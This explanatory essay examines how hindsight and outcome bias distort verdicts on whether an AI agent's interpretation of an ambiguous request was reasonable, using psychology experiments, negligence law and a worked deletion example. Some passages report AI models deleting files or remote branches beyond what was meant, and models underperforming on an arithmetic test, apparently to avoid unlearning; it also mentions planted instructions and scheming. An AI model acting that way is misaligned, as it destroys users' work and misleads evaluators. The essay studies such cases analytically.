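# Hindsight and outcome bias in judging whether an AI's interpretation of a request was reasonable

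## What a verdict of "unreasonable" claims, and the moment it is about

Hindsight bias is the tendency to rate an event as more foreseeable after learning that it happened. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision as worse after a bad result, even when the risk taken was the same. Psychologists have documented such effects since the 1970s, mostly in people judging other people. The same problem now arises when an AI system receives an unclear instruction, acts on one interpretation of it, and something goes wrong. Whoever decides whether that interpretation was reasonable usually knows about the damage before starting. The question is current, since verdicts on what Anthropic's model Claude did in cybersecurity evaluations shifted during 2026.

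### From request to action

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, so it can run commands, edit files or make purchases as well as write text. A person types a request, and software around the model adds the developer's standing instructions. The model then makes a series of tool calls, using the result of each in making the next. The record of the run is the log of instructions, model reasoning, tool calls and their outputs.

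An underspecified request leaves open something the AI must settle in order to act. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "book a flight to London", which omits the budget, the departure time and the traveller's patience with layovers. Even a more capable model cannot supply these, because they are facts about the user. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines a query as underspecified when its wording and the available context together do not determine one intended sequence of actions, so the same words can be clear in one setting and unclear in another. A reading is one way of interpreting the request, including what it permits and what it rules out.

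Agents respond to such requests in roughly three ways: they ask a question, state an assumption and proceed, or show no sign of having noticed a gap. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) uses these categories to classify the behavior of research agents. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) report in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that models often commit to a single interpretation, and that prompting them to do better makes them either ask about everything or ask questions too vague to help. A literature review in *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites one benchmark on which ten language models all asked too little, increasingly so as the conversation went on, and another on which agents tended to invent missing details.

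An agent can fill a gap in a request without doing anything wrong. In *our approach to the model spec*, OpenAI expects agents to fill in details on their own while carefully controlling side effects in the world. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith treat excessive caution as a real problem, on a par with the risk of harm. A reviewer therefore needs to find where the agent filled the gap and judge whether it did so well.

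A verdict of "unreasonable" is about the decision point, the moment when the AI committed to a reading of the request by acting on it. If the AI never noticed that the request had more than one reading, the record won't show it making a choice, but the decision point is still the first action that makes sense under one reading and not under the others. For example, if the request was "tidy this up", listing the files in a folder fits almost any reading, so the decision point comes later, when the AI does something like delete half of them.

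### Why reviewers ask whether the reading was reasonable

In a misbehavior report, a user, laboratory or evaluator alleges that an AI did something it should not have done. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a typical incident involving the company's coding agent. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are parallel lines of work in a code repository). The agent listed the branches on the remote server, selected those matching a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

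Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous, and all four can lead to the same action, such as a deletion. The agent may understand the user's goal but take more initiative than the user would approve. It may make an honest mistake about how far an action reaches, for instance by treating a shared resource as private. Someone may have planted instructions in a file or webpage that divert it. Or the model may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues a goal of its own.

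We ask whether a reading was reasonable in order to tell these apart. A reading is reasonable if a competent, careful agent could have acted on it, knowing only what the model could have known at the time. If such an agent could have made the same deletion, the deletion is weak evidence of a bad disposition, since well-behaved and badly behaved models would both produce it. An unreasonable reading is stronger evidence that something is wrong with the model, but the problem could be carelessness rather than a bad disposition.

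The verdict affects how a developer should respond. Askell and Carlsmith trace most foreseeable unsafe behavior to harmful values, limited knowledge, or a lack of the wisdom needed to turn good values and knowledge into good actions. A developer would fix each of these differently, and none of them is the right diagnosis if the instruction itself was at fault. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) likewise distinguishes an assistant that misunderstands "clean up my desktop" and deletes the files from one that understands its task but makes a mistake carrying it out.

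Gerson and Aditya show how much a model's behavior can depend on the wording of a request. In one of their test environments, DeepSeek R1 read a file stating that if it scored above 50% on arithmetic, its developers would not deploy it and would make it unlearn material. It could get nearly full marks, but it scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs. Its written reasoning often quoted another line of the prompt, about determining whether it could be deployed, and concluded that the user wanted a low score. After edits meant to make the user's intent clear, the rate fell to 4.2%, and for OpenAI's o3 it fell from 31.6% to zero. Gerson and Aditya conclude that confusion about intent fully explained the behavior. The edits also put the passage about consequences deeper in a longer file, so some of the drop may have come from the models paying less attention to it. Either way, the first impression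 that the model was protecting itself did not hold up. Investigators of real incidents can do something similar with a replay, running the model again from a chosen point in the record, with the record unchanged or edited.

When a replay isn't possible, reviewers rely on presumptions. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of public reports of AI systems covertly pursuing their own ends, instructs its classifier to assume a mundane error when uncertain. An agent that deletes files nobody asked it to delete may have a conflicting objective, or it may just have misunderstood or misremembered its instructions. The study adds that error will become a less plausible explanation for some kinds of behavior as models improve. The standard of a competent, careful agent therefore has to change as models improve.

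### Before and after

An ex ante judgment uses only what was knowable at the decision point, while an ex post judgment also uses later knowledge. "The agent's reading was wrong" is a valid ex post statement when, for example, the user wanted the remote branches kept and they were deleted. "The agent's reading was unreasonable" is a claim about the decision point, so information that arrived afterwards cannot make it true. A reading that turns out wrong may still have been reasonable. Unreasonable readings can also turn out right, though probably nobody reports them when they do.

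Working definitions in AI research do not always separate whether an interpretation was reasonable from how it turned out. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions, counts a misalignment only when a developer corrects the agent or pushes back. This is a sensible measure of friction, but it records readings that failed to match what the developer meant, whether or not a careful agent would have made the same guess. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) gives its labellers a rule closer to the ex ante standard: an action is not misaligned if one can reasonably interpret it as part of a legitimate workflow. Yet its definition of harmful unintended behavior covers an action that "produces or is likely to produce" harm. An agent could have estimated the likelihood of harm beforehand, but could not have known whether the harm would occur.

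Hindsight bias and outcome bias both let knowledge of the outcome influence a judgment that should rest on what was known beforehand. Hindsight bias raises a reviewer's estimate of the risk, so the loss looks like something the agent should have seen coming. Outcome bias changes the verdict even when that estimate stays the same, so correcting the estimate does not remove the bias. One remedy aimed at both is blinded review, by people or models who do not know how the case ended.

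### What goes into the verdict

The reviewer first has to establish what the AI could see. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) breaks an agent's work into observing, understanding, deciding and executing, and argues that investigators need full activity logs to find which step failed. These logs should include the prompts, the webpages and tool results that reached the model, its reasoning and its actions. The paper cautions that written reasoning does not always reflect how the model arrived at its output. What the AI could see also includes what it could easily have checked. If one quick, harmless command would have revealed who owned a table, an agent that skipped the command is not excused by not knowing the owner.

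The reviewer uses this material to work out which readings were open, and then needs three quantities: p, the chance, on the evidence available at the decision point, that the reading the agent acted on was wrong; L, the expected loss if it was wrong; and c, the burden of asking first, meaning the user's time and attention and any delay. The burden c varies a good deal. A question takes minutes if the user is at their desk, but may stall a job until morning if it comes at midnight. Researchers set or manipulate c in their studies. *LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks with deliberately incomplete instructions, changes how burdensome the agent perceives asking the user to be. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies no penalty to short messages and a penalty that grows with length to long ones.

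Real reviews seldom state all three. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes how the company re-graded coding sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It scored the severity of the harm separately from how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Separating the two is a good start. Neither score is an estimate of p, though the explicitness of the request bears on it.

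### The Hand formula, adapted

American negligence law has a well-known formula for combining quantities like these. It comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that sank in New York Harbor with nobody on board. An attendant could have called for help and prevented many of the losses. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent when B is less than P times L. The court thought it fair to require an attendant during daylight working hours in a crowded harbor.

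According to Jaeger's *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs*, the American Law Institute, whose Restatements summarize American law for judges, largely adopted the formula in 2010. It named the *foreseeable* likelihood of harm, its *foreseeable* severity and the burden of precautions as the primary factors. The word "foreseeable" means the test depends on what could be foreseen at the time of the decision. L is likewise the harm risked, regardless of what harm results.

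When a request is underspecified, the obvious precaution for an AI agent is to ask. So c replaces B, and acting without asking is reasonable when pL is less than c.

Dong and colleagues, who design AI agents, reached the same rule from decision theory. They define the value of a question as the expected result of the best action after hearing the answer, minus the expected result of the best action now. The agent asks only if that value exceeds c, the burden of asking. Suppose the answer would settle the matter completely, and the only risk in acting now is a loss L with probability p. Asking then removes an expected loss of pL, so the agent should go ahead without asking whenever pL is below c. The decision depends on the size of the loss as well as its probability. A common alternative lets the agent act once its confidence passes a fixed threshold, which ignores how bad a mistake would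 be. Across tasks ranging from guessing animals to medical diagnosis, their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

Few cases come with numbers, so the adapted formula is mainly useful for showing where two reviewers disagree. It also tests only one precaution at a time, so a reviewer who finds that the agent did not need to ask may still find that it should have made a backup.

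Kantian theorists of negligence object to this weighing. On their view it is unreasonable to impose a significant risk on people who have not consented to it, and in the stricter versions the burden of avoiding the risk is irrelevant. Jaeger cites *Bolton v. Stone*, a 1951 English case about a woman hit by a ball from a cricket ground, in which Lord Reid thought it wrong to consider how difficult remedial measures would be. The objection has less force when the person who would have to answer the question would also suffer the loss, as when a developer delegates work on their own data. If the data belong to another team, that team bears the risk while someone else is spared the interruption. Comparing only pL with c leaves out this difference, which most people would care about.

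### The test-data example

A developer tells an agent working on a database to "clear out the old test data". One table is clearly test data. A second has a less descriptive name, but its rows look machine-generated and nobody has touched it for a year. The request covers only the first table on a narrow reading and both tables on a broad one. The agent takes the broad reading and deletes both without asking. Its decision point is the command that deletes the second table.

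Asking would have taken the developer 5 minutes (c = 5). Rebuilding the second table, if the developer turns out to need it, would take 200 minutes (L = 200). On the evidence the agent had, there was a 2% chance that the developer wanted to keep the table (p = 0.02). The expected loss from acting without asking was therefore pL = 4 minutes, which is less than the 5 minutes needed to ask, so acting was reasonable.

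Now suppose that, unlikely as it was, the developer did need the table. A reviewer who knows this reads the same record, sees the vague table name as a warning rather than a minor doubt, and puts the chance of error at 10%. Then pL = 20, four times the burden of asking, and the same act looks indefensible. The reviewer's estimate has risen even though the loss added nothing to what the agent could see when it made the decision.

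| Reviewer | p | pL (minutes) | c (minutes) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges from the decision point | 0.02 | 4 | 5 | Reasonable |
| Knows of the loss and overestimates the risk (hindsight bias) | 0.10 | 20 | 5 | Unreasonable |
| Knows of the loss, estimates the risk correctly, condemns anyway (outcome bias) | 0.02 | 4 | 5 | Unreasonable |

The verdict changes well below 10%, at p = 5/200 = 0.025, where pL equals c. That is only half a percentage point above the correct figure. In general, a reviewer has to overestimate p by a factor of c/(pL) to reverse a finding of "reasonable", so a small error changes the verdict only in a close case. Here the factor is 1.25. If the table had taken 20 minutes to rebuild, the factor would have been 12.5, and a reviewer who put p five times too high would still have reached the right verdict.

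Hindsight can also distort L, which should be the loss that the agent could have expected. If the table happened to hold figures for a meeting the next morning, and losing it led to two days of extra work, a reviewer may be tempted to enter two days for L.

The example assumes that asking was the only precaution available. Suppose the agent could have copied the table first, in one minute, and that restoring the table from the copy would have taken 10 minutes instead of 200. The copy would have saved 0.02 × 190 = 3.8 minutes on average, more than the minute needed to make it. The agent should then have made the copy, and would not have needed to ask.

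### What people weigh when they judge reasonableness

American law usually leaves the question of reasonable care to juries with little guidance, and there is some evidence on how untrained people answer it. Jaeger ran five experiments in which 1,046 people read a short negligence case that stated B, P and L in plain language and rated the defendant's negligence on an eight-point scale. In the first, a farmer chose a cheaper method over a safer one, and a landslide destroyed the neighbor's barn. The safer method cost either $6 or $100,000 more (B), the risk of a landslide was 0.2% or 20% (P), and the barn was worth $4,000 or $400,000 (L).

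Ratings averaged 5.9 when the precaution was cheap and 4.3 when it was expensive, so people did respond to cost. They averaged 5.6 at the high probability and 4.7 at the low one, regardless of what the Hand formula implied. The value of the barn made no difference. Probability had an independent effect in all five experiments, the burden of precaution mattered in four, and the size of the loss had an independent effect in one. The effect of probability persisted even when Jaeger did the arithmetic for participants and told them which method cost-benefit analysis favored. When asked what had influenced them, participants in most of the experiments did not single out probability.

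People do weigh the inputs, then, but not as the formula prescribes. The inputs never explained more than 21% of the variation in ratings, so a good deal of the judgment also comes from elsewhere. In a case modelled on *Bolton v. Stone*, 69% of participants found the defendant negligent for not spending $14,400 to remove a 1% chance of a $600 injury, an expected loss of $6. Jaeger suggests that participants may have held it against the defendants that they knew of the risk, or may in effect have made them pay for any harm they caused. Knowing the outcome may also have made participants harsher. The harm had already happened in every case, and Jaeger cites earlier studies in which lay judgments of reasonableness varied with the outcome. These experiments had no version in which nobody was hurt, so they cannot show how much of the severity came from knowing the outcome.

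They also told participants the probability, which is the hardest thing for a reviewer to judge. Someone reading the record of an AI agent's run has to estimate p from table names, timestamps and the wording of a request. Of all the inputs, p changed lay verdicts most consistently, and hindsight bias distorts a reviewer's estimate of it.

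## How knowing the outcome makes harm look foreseeable

### Fischhoff's experiments

Research on hindsight bias began with Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, published in 1975 and reprinted in 2003. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know. One passage described the war that the British in India began against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. The Gurkhas numbered only about 12,000, but they fought bravely on ground that suited them. The older British commanders knew only how to fight on the plains, and their officers became cautious only after some sharp defeats. The students then estimated the probability of four possible endings, with the estimates adding up to 100%.

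One group read only the passage. Each of four other groups read it with an extra sentence that presented one of the endings as fact, so three of the four learned something false. The English-speaking students gave these answers:

| Ending | Average estimate from students who read no ending | Average estimate from students who read that this ending happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
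| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, covering the war, a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. Together they provided 24 comparisons like those in the table. The estimate rose in all 24, by between 3.6 and 23.4 percentage points and by 10.8 on average. The odds roughly doubled on average, and rose by a larger factor when an ending had seemed unlikely beforehand.

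This matters for AI incidents because the harm often had only a small chance of happening. If hindsight doubles a reviewer's estimate of a 2% risk to about 4%, that is enough to reverse the verdict on the agent that deleted the old test table. Applying the doubling to a 2% risk is an extrapolation, because the least likely ending in Fischhoff's study started at 6.3%.

Knowing the outcome also makes the alternatives seem less likely. Students who read that the British had won put the chance of a Gurkha victory at 14.3%, compared with 21.3% among students who weren't told the outcome. A reviewer who knows that a run ended well may likewise underestimate the risk the agent took.

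The students also rated how much each fact in the passage had mattered, on a seven-point scale. Among the Hebrew-speaking students, the fact that the officers became cautious only late scored 5.78 with those who had read of a British victory, 4.11 with those who had read of a Gurkha victory, and 4.28 with those who had read no ending. So the ending changed which facts looked important as well as how likely the result seemed.

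In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 other students the endings and asked them to answer as if they did not know what had happened. The average rise was 9.2 points, barely less than before. In the Gurkha case, the rise was clear this time for only one of the four endings, and Fischhoff saw no reason for this other than chance. Either the students did not notice how the ending had changed their judgment, or they noticed and could not undo it. They also believed they would have seen the importance of the same facts without knowing the ending.

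A third experiment comes closest to the task of a reviewer, who must set aside the outcome to judge what a careful agent would have thought at the decision point. Fischhoff asked 94 students to guess how other students, who did not know the ending, had answered. Those who knew the ending guessed too high by 8.7 points on average. Their high guesses can't be defended as learning from the ending, even though an ending can carry real information about how risky a situation was, because the other students did not have that information.

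### The parts of the bias that affect a reviewer

Psychologists now divide hindsight bias into three components, which *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) sums up as "I said it would happen", "It had to happen" and "I knew it would happen".

In the first, people misremember their own forecast. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Weeks or months later, if people believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they actually had. Someone who first sees an AI incident after the damage has no forecast to misremember. A developer who assessed the model's risks before release could still misremember that assessment, but a written copy would show what they had predicted.

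The second component is inevitability, a belief about the situation itself. The students in Fischhoff's study showed it when they gave a higher probability to the ending they had been told about. In a review, it raises the reviewer's estimate of p, the chance that the agent's reading was wrong.

*Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* (Groß and Bayen, 2021) describes a study by Hastie and colleagues in which participants reviewed information about a hazardous stretch of railway. Those who learned that a serious accident had followed were more inclined to say that they had foreseen it. Researchers usually measure foreseeability as people's beliefs about what they themselves could have predicted, but a reviewer can easily extend such a belief to the agent: "I would have seen this coming, so the agent should have." Fischhoff's third experiment suggests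 that people do reason this way, since the students' guesses about others closely resembled the answers they thought they would have given themselves.

How inevitable an outcome seems depends a good deal on how well people can explain it. According to Roese and Vohs, new information strengthens the memories that fit it, and people then build a causal story from those memories. A better story produces more hindsight bias. Even a surprising outcome can increase the bias if people find an explanation that removes the surprise. In several experiments, people who had to give two reasons for an outcome showed more hindsight bias than people who had to give ten, apparently because they took the ease of finding two reasons as a sign that the outcome had been predictable. Reviewers may therefore overestimate the risk most when an incident has a neat one-line explanation.

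A reviewer's own stake can make harm seem more or less foreseeable. Roese and Vohs suggest that people who feel they had control over a bad outcome tend to say nobody could have seen it coming, which protects them from blame, while bystanders tend to say they knew it all along. If this carries over to AI incidents, a developer reviewing its own model will be inclined to find the harm unforeseeable, and an outside critic to find it obvious.

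### How large the effect is

Two meta-analyses found that hindsight bias is fairly small on average. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found a correlation of r = 0.17. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 95 studies and found d = 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.42), where d is the gap between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. With groups of equal size, r = 0.17 is equivalent to a d of about 0.35, so the two estimates are close.

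If the estimates in each group follow a bell curve, d = 0.39 means that about 65% of the people who know the outcome give a higher estimate than the average person who does not know it. Without any bias, the figure would be 50%.

The effect on a reviewer may be smaller than these averages. Both analyses found that almanac questions, which ask for facts such as the distance between two cities, produce especially large effects. Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects for real events and case histories, which are more like an incident report.

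Christensen-Szalanski and Willham also calculated what share of people might make a different decision because of the bias. Their estimates ranged from 0% to a maximum of between 7% and 27%, depending on how familiar the task was and what people learned about the outcome.

Recent attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, ran a very close replication with 890 people and found the bias. FORRT's replication catalogue entry, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, gives their average effect as d = 0.60, well above the average in the meta-analyses. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study*, tested 431 people in Brazil and found no difference between judgments made with and without knowledge of the ending. An exploratory analysis combining all their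 comparisons gave d = 0.12. The printed confidence interval, 0.07 to 0.37, is lopsided around that figure and may contain a misprint.

FORRT also lists a second failure, from 2024, but its summary is almost word for word the same as the Brazilian study's, so the two may describe the same data. There is probably one clear success and one failure. A single failure does not outweigh a positive average across 95 studies, but it suggests that the effect varies between populations or materials, so reviewers cannot correct for hindsight by subtracting 10 points from every estimate.

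### The Duluth flood case

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether hindsight changes judgments of negligence. They asked 76 Stanford undergraduates whether the city of Duluth should employ someone to watch a new drawbridge in winter, when the river usually froze and boats stopped running. Ice or debris could catch under the bridge and dam the river, and an operator could prevent a flood by raising the bridge. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1 million of damage, so the precaution was worth taking only if the chance of a preventable flood exceeded 10% a year. These figures supplied the burden and the loss in the Hand formula, and the students had to estimate only the probability.

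Everyone watched a slide show with a recording of about 30 minutes in which six witnesses gave evidence. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the previous 60 years, though never the height of the new bridge. One dock inspector had not seen a boat break loose in winter in ten years. A retired inspector thought it had happened four or five times in 40 years, but could not recall a specific occasion.

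In the foresight condition, the students heard this evidence at a planning meeting and decided whether the city should hire the operator. In the hindsight condition, the students heard it at a trial. The city had decided not to hire the operator, and during the first winter a barge broke loose and lodged under the bridge with some ice. The river flooded a bakery, whose owner sued. The judge told the students to estimate the probability from what the city could have known when it made its decision.

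In foresight, at a planning meeting, 6 of 25 students (24%) would have hired the operator. In hindsight, at a trial, 15 of 26 (57.7%) held the city liable for not hiring one. In a third group, who heard the trial with an added warning about hindsight, 14 of 25 (56%) did so. Across the two trial groups, 56.9% held the city liable for a choice that 76% of the students at the planning meeting had made.

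The students at the trials also gave significantly higher probabilities. Kamin and Rachlinski report the averages separately for each verdict:

| | Foresight | Hindsight (both trial groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Would hire the operator, or held the city liable | 15.85% | 17.78% |
| Would not hire, or cleared the city | 7.03% | 6.53% |

Weighted by number of students, these average estimates come to about 9% overall in foresight and 13% in hindsight. The increase of about four points is modest, but it crosses the 10% line, which helps explain how it could go with such a large change in the verdicts.

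However, the estimates may not have driven the verdicts. Among students who reached the same verdict, the foresight and hindsight groups gave similar probabilities, and many students answered exactly 5% or 15%. Some may have first decided whether the city was to blame and then picked a number on the appropriate side of 10%. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge this possibility but still think hindsight drove the verdicts. If the students did choose the verdict first, the result could be due as much to outcome bias as to hindsight bias.

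The experiment had other weaknesses. With about 25 students in each group, the true gap between foresight and hindsight could plausibly be anything from about 8 to 59 percentage points. People are also more inclined to assign blame in a trial than in a planning meeting, which could account for some of the gap. And the results do not show which group had the better estimate, since people may underestimate a danger before it causes harm. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that a better estimate in hindsight would not make the verdicts fair, because courts are supposed to judge defendants by what looked reasonable before the accident.

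### Judges and other professionals

A 2016 article by Oeberst and Goeckenjan found that hindsight biased judges' assessments of negligence, according to Palo Alto University's summary, *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*. Kamin and Rachlinski cite earlier studies that found hindsight bias in surgeons appraising surgical cases and physicians assessing a diagnosis.

It is less clear whether expertise reduces the bias. According to Roese and Vohs, the 1991 meta-analysis found less bias among experts, but the 2004 one, which used a stricter definition of expertise, found no relation. Experts' better forecasts should reduce the bias, but reviewers of AI incidents may have little experience forecasting how an agent's run will end, since most see cases only after something has gone wrong.

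Much of the evidence on professionals comes from written scenarios. Berthet (2022), in *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals' Decision-Making*, warns that results from such studies in medicine and law may not carry over to real work. A judge in a real case has more time and evidence than a participant reading a page of text, and has to give reasons. It is hard to say whether these differences weaken the bias, since more evidence also gives a judge more material for a convincing story.

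Biased verdicts can affect behavior before anything goes wrong. Bigus and Georgiou (2025), in *How to Design Auditor Liability When Judges Suffer from Hindsight Bias*, analyzed a model in which auditors know that judges will overestimate the chance that the auditors were careless. In response, the auditors probably work harder than is worthwhile. Similarly, if a developer trains an AI agent on hindsight-biased verdicts, the agent may learn to interrupt users with questions that are not worth their time.

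### Whether worse harm enlarges the bias

The evidence is mixed on whether hindsight bias is stronger after a disaster than after a minor mishap. According to an encyclopedia entry, *Hindsight bias* (2018), jurors' bias in medical malpractice suits tends to grow with the severity of the outcome. But Guilbault and colleagues found larger effects in studies with neutral outcomes than in studies with good or bad ones. That difference may partly reflect the materials, because almanac questions usually have neutral answers and produce large effects anyway.

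Studies of people's own misfortunes also conflict. Groß and Bayen describe one in which manufacturing workers who had lost their jobs showed less hindsight bias about the layoffs than workers who had kept theirs. Other studies, including one by Tykocinski on Benjamin Netanyahu's supporters after the 1999 Israeli election, found more bias after a personal disappointment. People may call their own losses unforeseeable to avoid blaming themselves, or inevitable to make them easier to accept. Reviewers of AI incidents have usually not suffered the loss, so the malpractice cases are the better comparison. Even in those cases, outcome bias alone could make a verdict harsher after a worse injury, without a higher estimate of the risk.

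### Reading an agent's record when the ending is known

None of these experiments used the record of an AI agent, so what follows is an inference from studies of people. Suppose a developer tells an agent to "free up space on the build server" and leaves for the night. The agent runs 300 commands and deletes a folder of old build files. One of those files was the only copy of a release that a customer still needed. A single line in the tool outputs shows that someone had opened the file three days earlier.

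A reader who knows about the lost release will search the record for signs of it and soon find the line about the file. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter on the intelligence that preceded Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." In *Hindsight bias*, a later account of his work, he recalls how people blamed the naval commander at Pearl Harbor for missing signals that were buried in noise. The agent likewise read that line among hundreds of others, without knowing which of them would matter.

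The reader is also likely to overlook similar lines that led to no harm. Suppose 40 of the outputs contained something equally odd, such as a recent date or an unfamiliar owner, and that such oddities mean trouble one time in 50. If the developer takes five minutes to answer each question, asking about all 40 would take 200 minutes. If each loss destroys 200 minutes of work, asking would save 40 × 0.02 × 200 = 160 minutes on average, which is less than the time spent on the questions. A reader who sees one warning followed by one loss has no reason to do this calculation.

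The reader can overlook other interpretations of the request in the same way. The agent might have taken "free up space" to cover only temporary files, which could have left the disk too full for the next morning's build. Or it might have stopped to ask and waited until the developer woke up. Both risks were just as real when the agent had to choose, but neither materialized, so the reader never has to consider them. If the build had failed because the agent was too cautious, the nearly full disk would have looked like the obvious warning.

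The reader can now tell a simple story in which the agent saw the date, ignored it and deleted the file. Roese and Vohs warn that hindsight encourages people to stop at one cause, and that their first explanation tends to be what an individual did. Here, that individual is the agent. The story leaves out the missing backup, the permission to delete and the vague instruction, which also contributed to the loss.

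Medical training offers a close parallel. Motavalli and Nestel (2016), in *Complexity in simulation-based education*, describe an exercise in which a medical student and a nursing student treated a simulated patient with nausea and dizziness. The patient's blood pressure dipped, recovered briefly and then collapsed, and the medical student sent for help only after the patient's heart stopped. After watching a video of the exercise, the group agreed that he should have called much earlier. Motavalli and Nestel object that the cardiac arrest was not bound to happen, and that sending the nursing student for help would have left the medical student alone with the patient. They present the exercise as an illustration and did not measure bias, but they cite research in which video replays increased hindsight bias, apparently because a replay shows events leading smoothly to their outcome. Reading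 an agent's record from the first command to the deletion may have the same effect.

A complete log does not prevent hindsight bias. Fischhoff's students had the whole passage in front of them, but knowing the ending still changed which facts they thought important. In the two versions where he asked, students who knew the ending also said they relied less on the passage and more on outside knowledge. A reviewer who relies on outside knowledge in this way may assume the agent had information it didn't.

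Knowing the outcome can also change how a reader interprets the agent's written reasoning. Suppose the agent wrote, "Someone opened this recently, but it is probably safe to delete." A reader who knows about the loss may take this as proof that the agent understood the danger and went ahead anyway. If nobody had needed the file, the same sentence would probably have seemed like ordinary care.

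## Why the same risk is judged more harshly after a bad result, and whether machines fare worse

A reviewer of the test-data example could accept that the chance of error was only 2% and still call the deletion unreasonable because the developer lost 200 minutes of work. This is outcome bias, and psychologists had to separate it from hindsight bias to show that it exists.

### Separating outcome bias from hindsight bias

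Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, distinguished two ways that knowing the outcome can change people's verdict on a decision. It can change how probable they think the outcome was, which then changes the verdict, or it can change the verdict directly.

The two routes can be written as a sum. Let V(p, o) be how harshly a reviewer judges a decision, given a believed risk p and a known outcome o. Let p₁ be the risk estimated by a reviewer who knows of harm, and p₀ the risk estimated by one who knows that all went well. The gap between their verdicts is then

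V(p₁, harm) − V(p₀, no harm) = [V(p₁, harm) − V(p₀, harm)] + [V(p₀, harm) − V(p₀, no harm)].

The first bracket is the part of the gap due to hindsight bias, and the second is the part due to outcome bias. If an experimenter gets both reviewers to accept the same probability, the first bracket is zero and any remaining gap is due to outcome bias.

A bad outcome can, however, be evidence of something the decision maker knew and the judge does not. If a patient dies, the doctor may have ignored a warning that nobody mentioned to the judge. Baron and Hershey therefore told participants everything relevant that the decision maker knew, including the odds, so that they could learn nothing more about the decision from the outcome.

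### Surgery, gambles and card decks

In the first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man had stopped working because of a painful heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. On a simple calculation, the operation offered an average of 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years, compared with 10 without it. His physician decided to operate. In some versions the operation succeeded, and in others the man died.

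The students rated the quality of the thinking behind each decision from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). A rating of 0 meant the decision and its opposite were equally good.

| Decision | Average rating after success | Average rating after failure |
|---|---|---|
| Physician chooses heart surgery | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Patient chooses heart surgery | 1.00 | 0.75 |
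| Physician chooses liver surgery | 0.45 | −0.30 |
| Patient chooses liver surgery | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| Physician picks one of two equally good tests, which indicates disease A | −0.07 | −1.30 |
| Physician picks one of two equally good tests, which indicates disease B | −0.22 | −1.35 |
| Physician orders a worthless test, then treats the patient regardless | 1.15 | 1.20 |

On average, ratings were 0.70 points higher after success than after failure, and only the worthless test showed no such gap. The design probably understated the effect, because each student rated both versions of every case and many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier answer. Students gave the two versions the same rating in 46% of pairs, rated the success higher in 44% and rated the failure higher in 9%.

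Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven gave significantly higher ratings after successes. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated successes higher on average.

In medical cases, participants may not have heard everything relevant to the decision, so Baron and Hershey also used gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his decision to gamble 7.5 on average when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

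The outcome of the option he rejected also affected the ratings. When he took the safe $200, participants rated the choice at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. A replay that shows how the alternative would have turned out could influence reviewers of AI incidents in the same way.

The bias also affected predictions. In another experiment, participants rated from 0 to 100 how competent each physician would be in future. They knew that the physician had not performed the operation and had only the information they had read themselves. Ratings were still 3.4 points higher after good outcomes, even though Baron and Hershey had excluded anyone who thought outcomes should count. The effect is small, but it suggests how one unlucky deletion could lower a reviewer's overall opinion of a model.

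In the last experiment, no participant saw two versions of the same case. Students in a class on decision making imagined that another student was choosing decks of cards for both of them, and that each would win $20 for a red card. One deck was ordinary, and the other was a "mystery deck" with an unknown share of red cards. In one condition, the other student drew from the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching made sense after a black card, which suggested that the mystery deck had few red ones, but after a red card there was a good argument for staying. A student who switched after losing had therefore made a better decision than one who switched after winning.

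Participants reacted the other way. After two wins, 13 of 29 became more willing to let the student choose for them again, and 1 became less willing. After two losses, 3 of 29 became more willing and 12 less willing.

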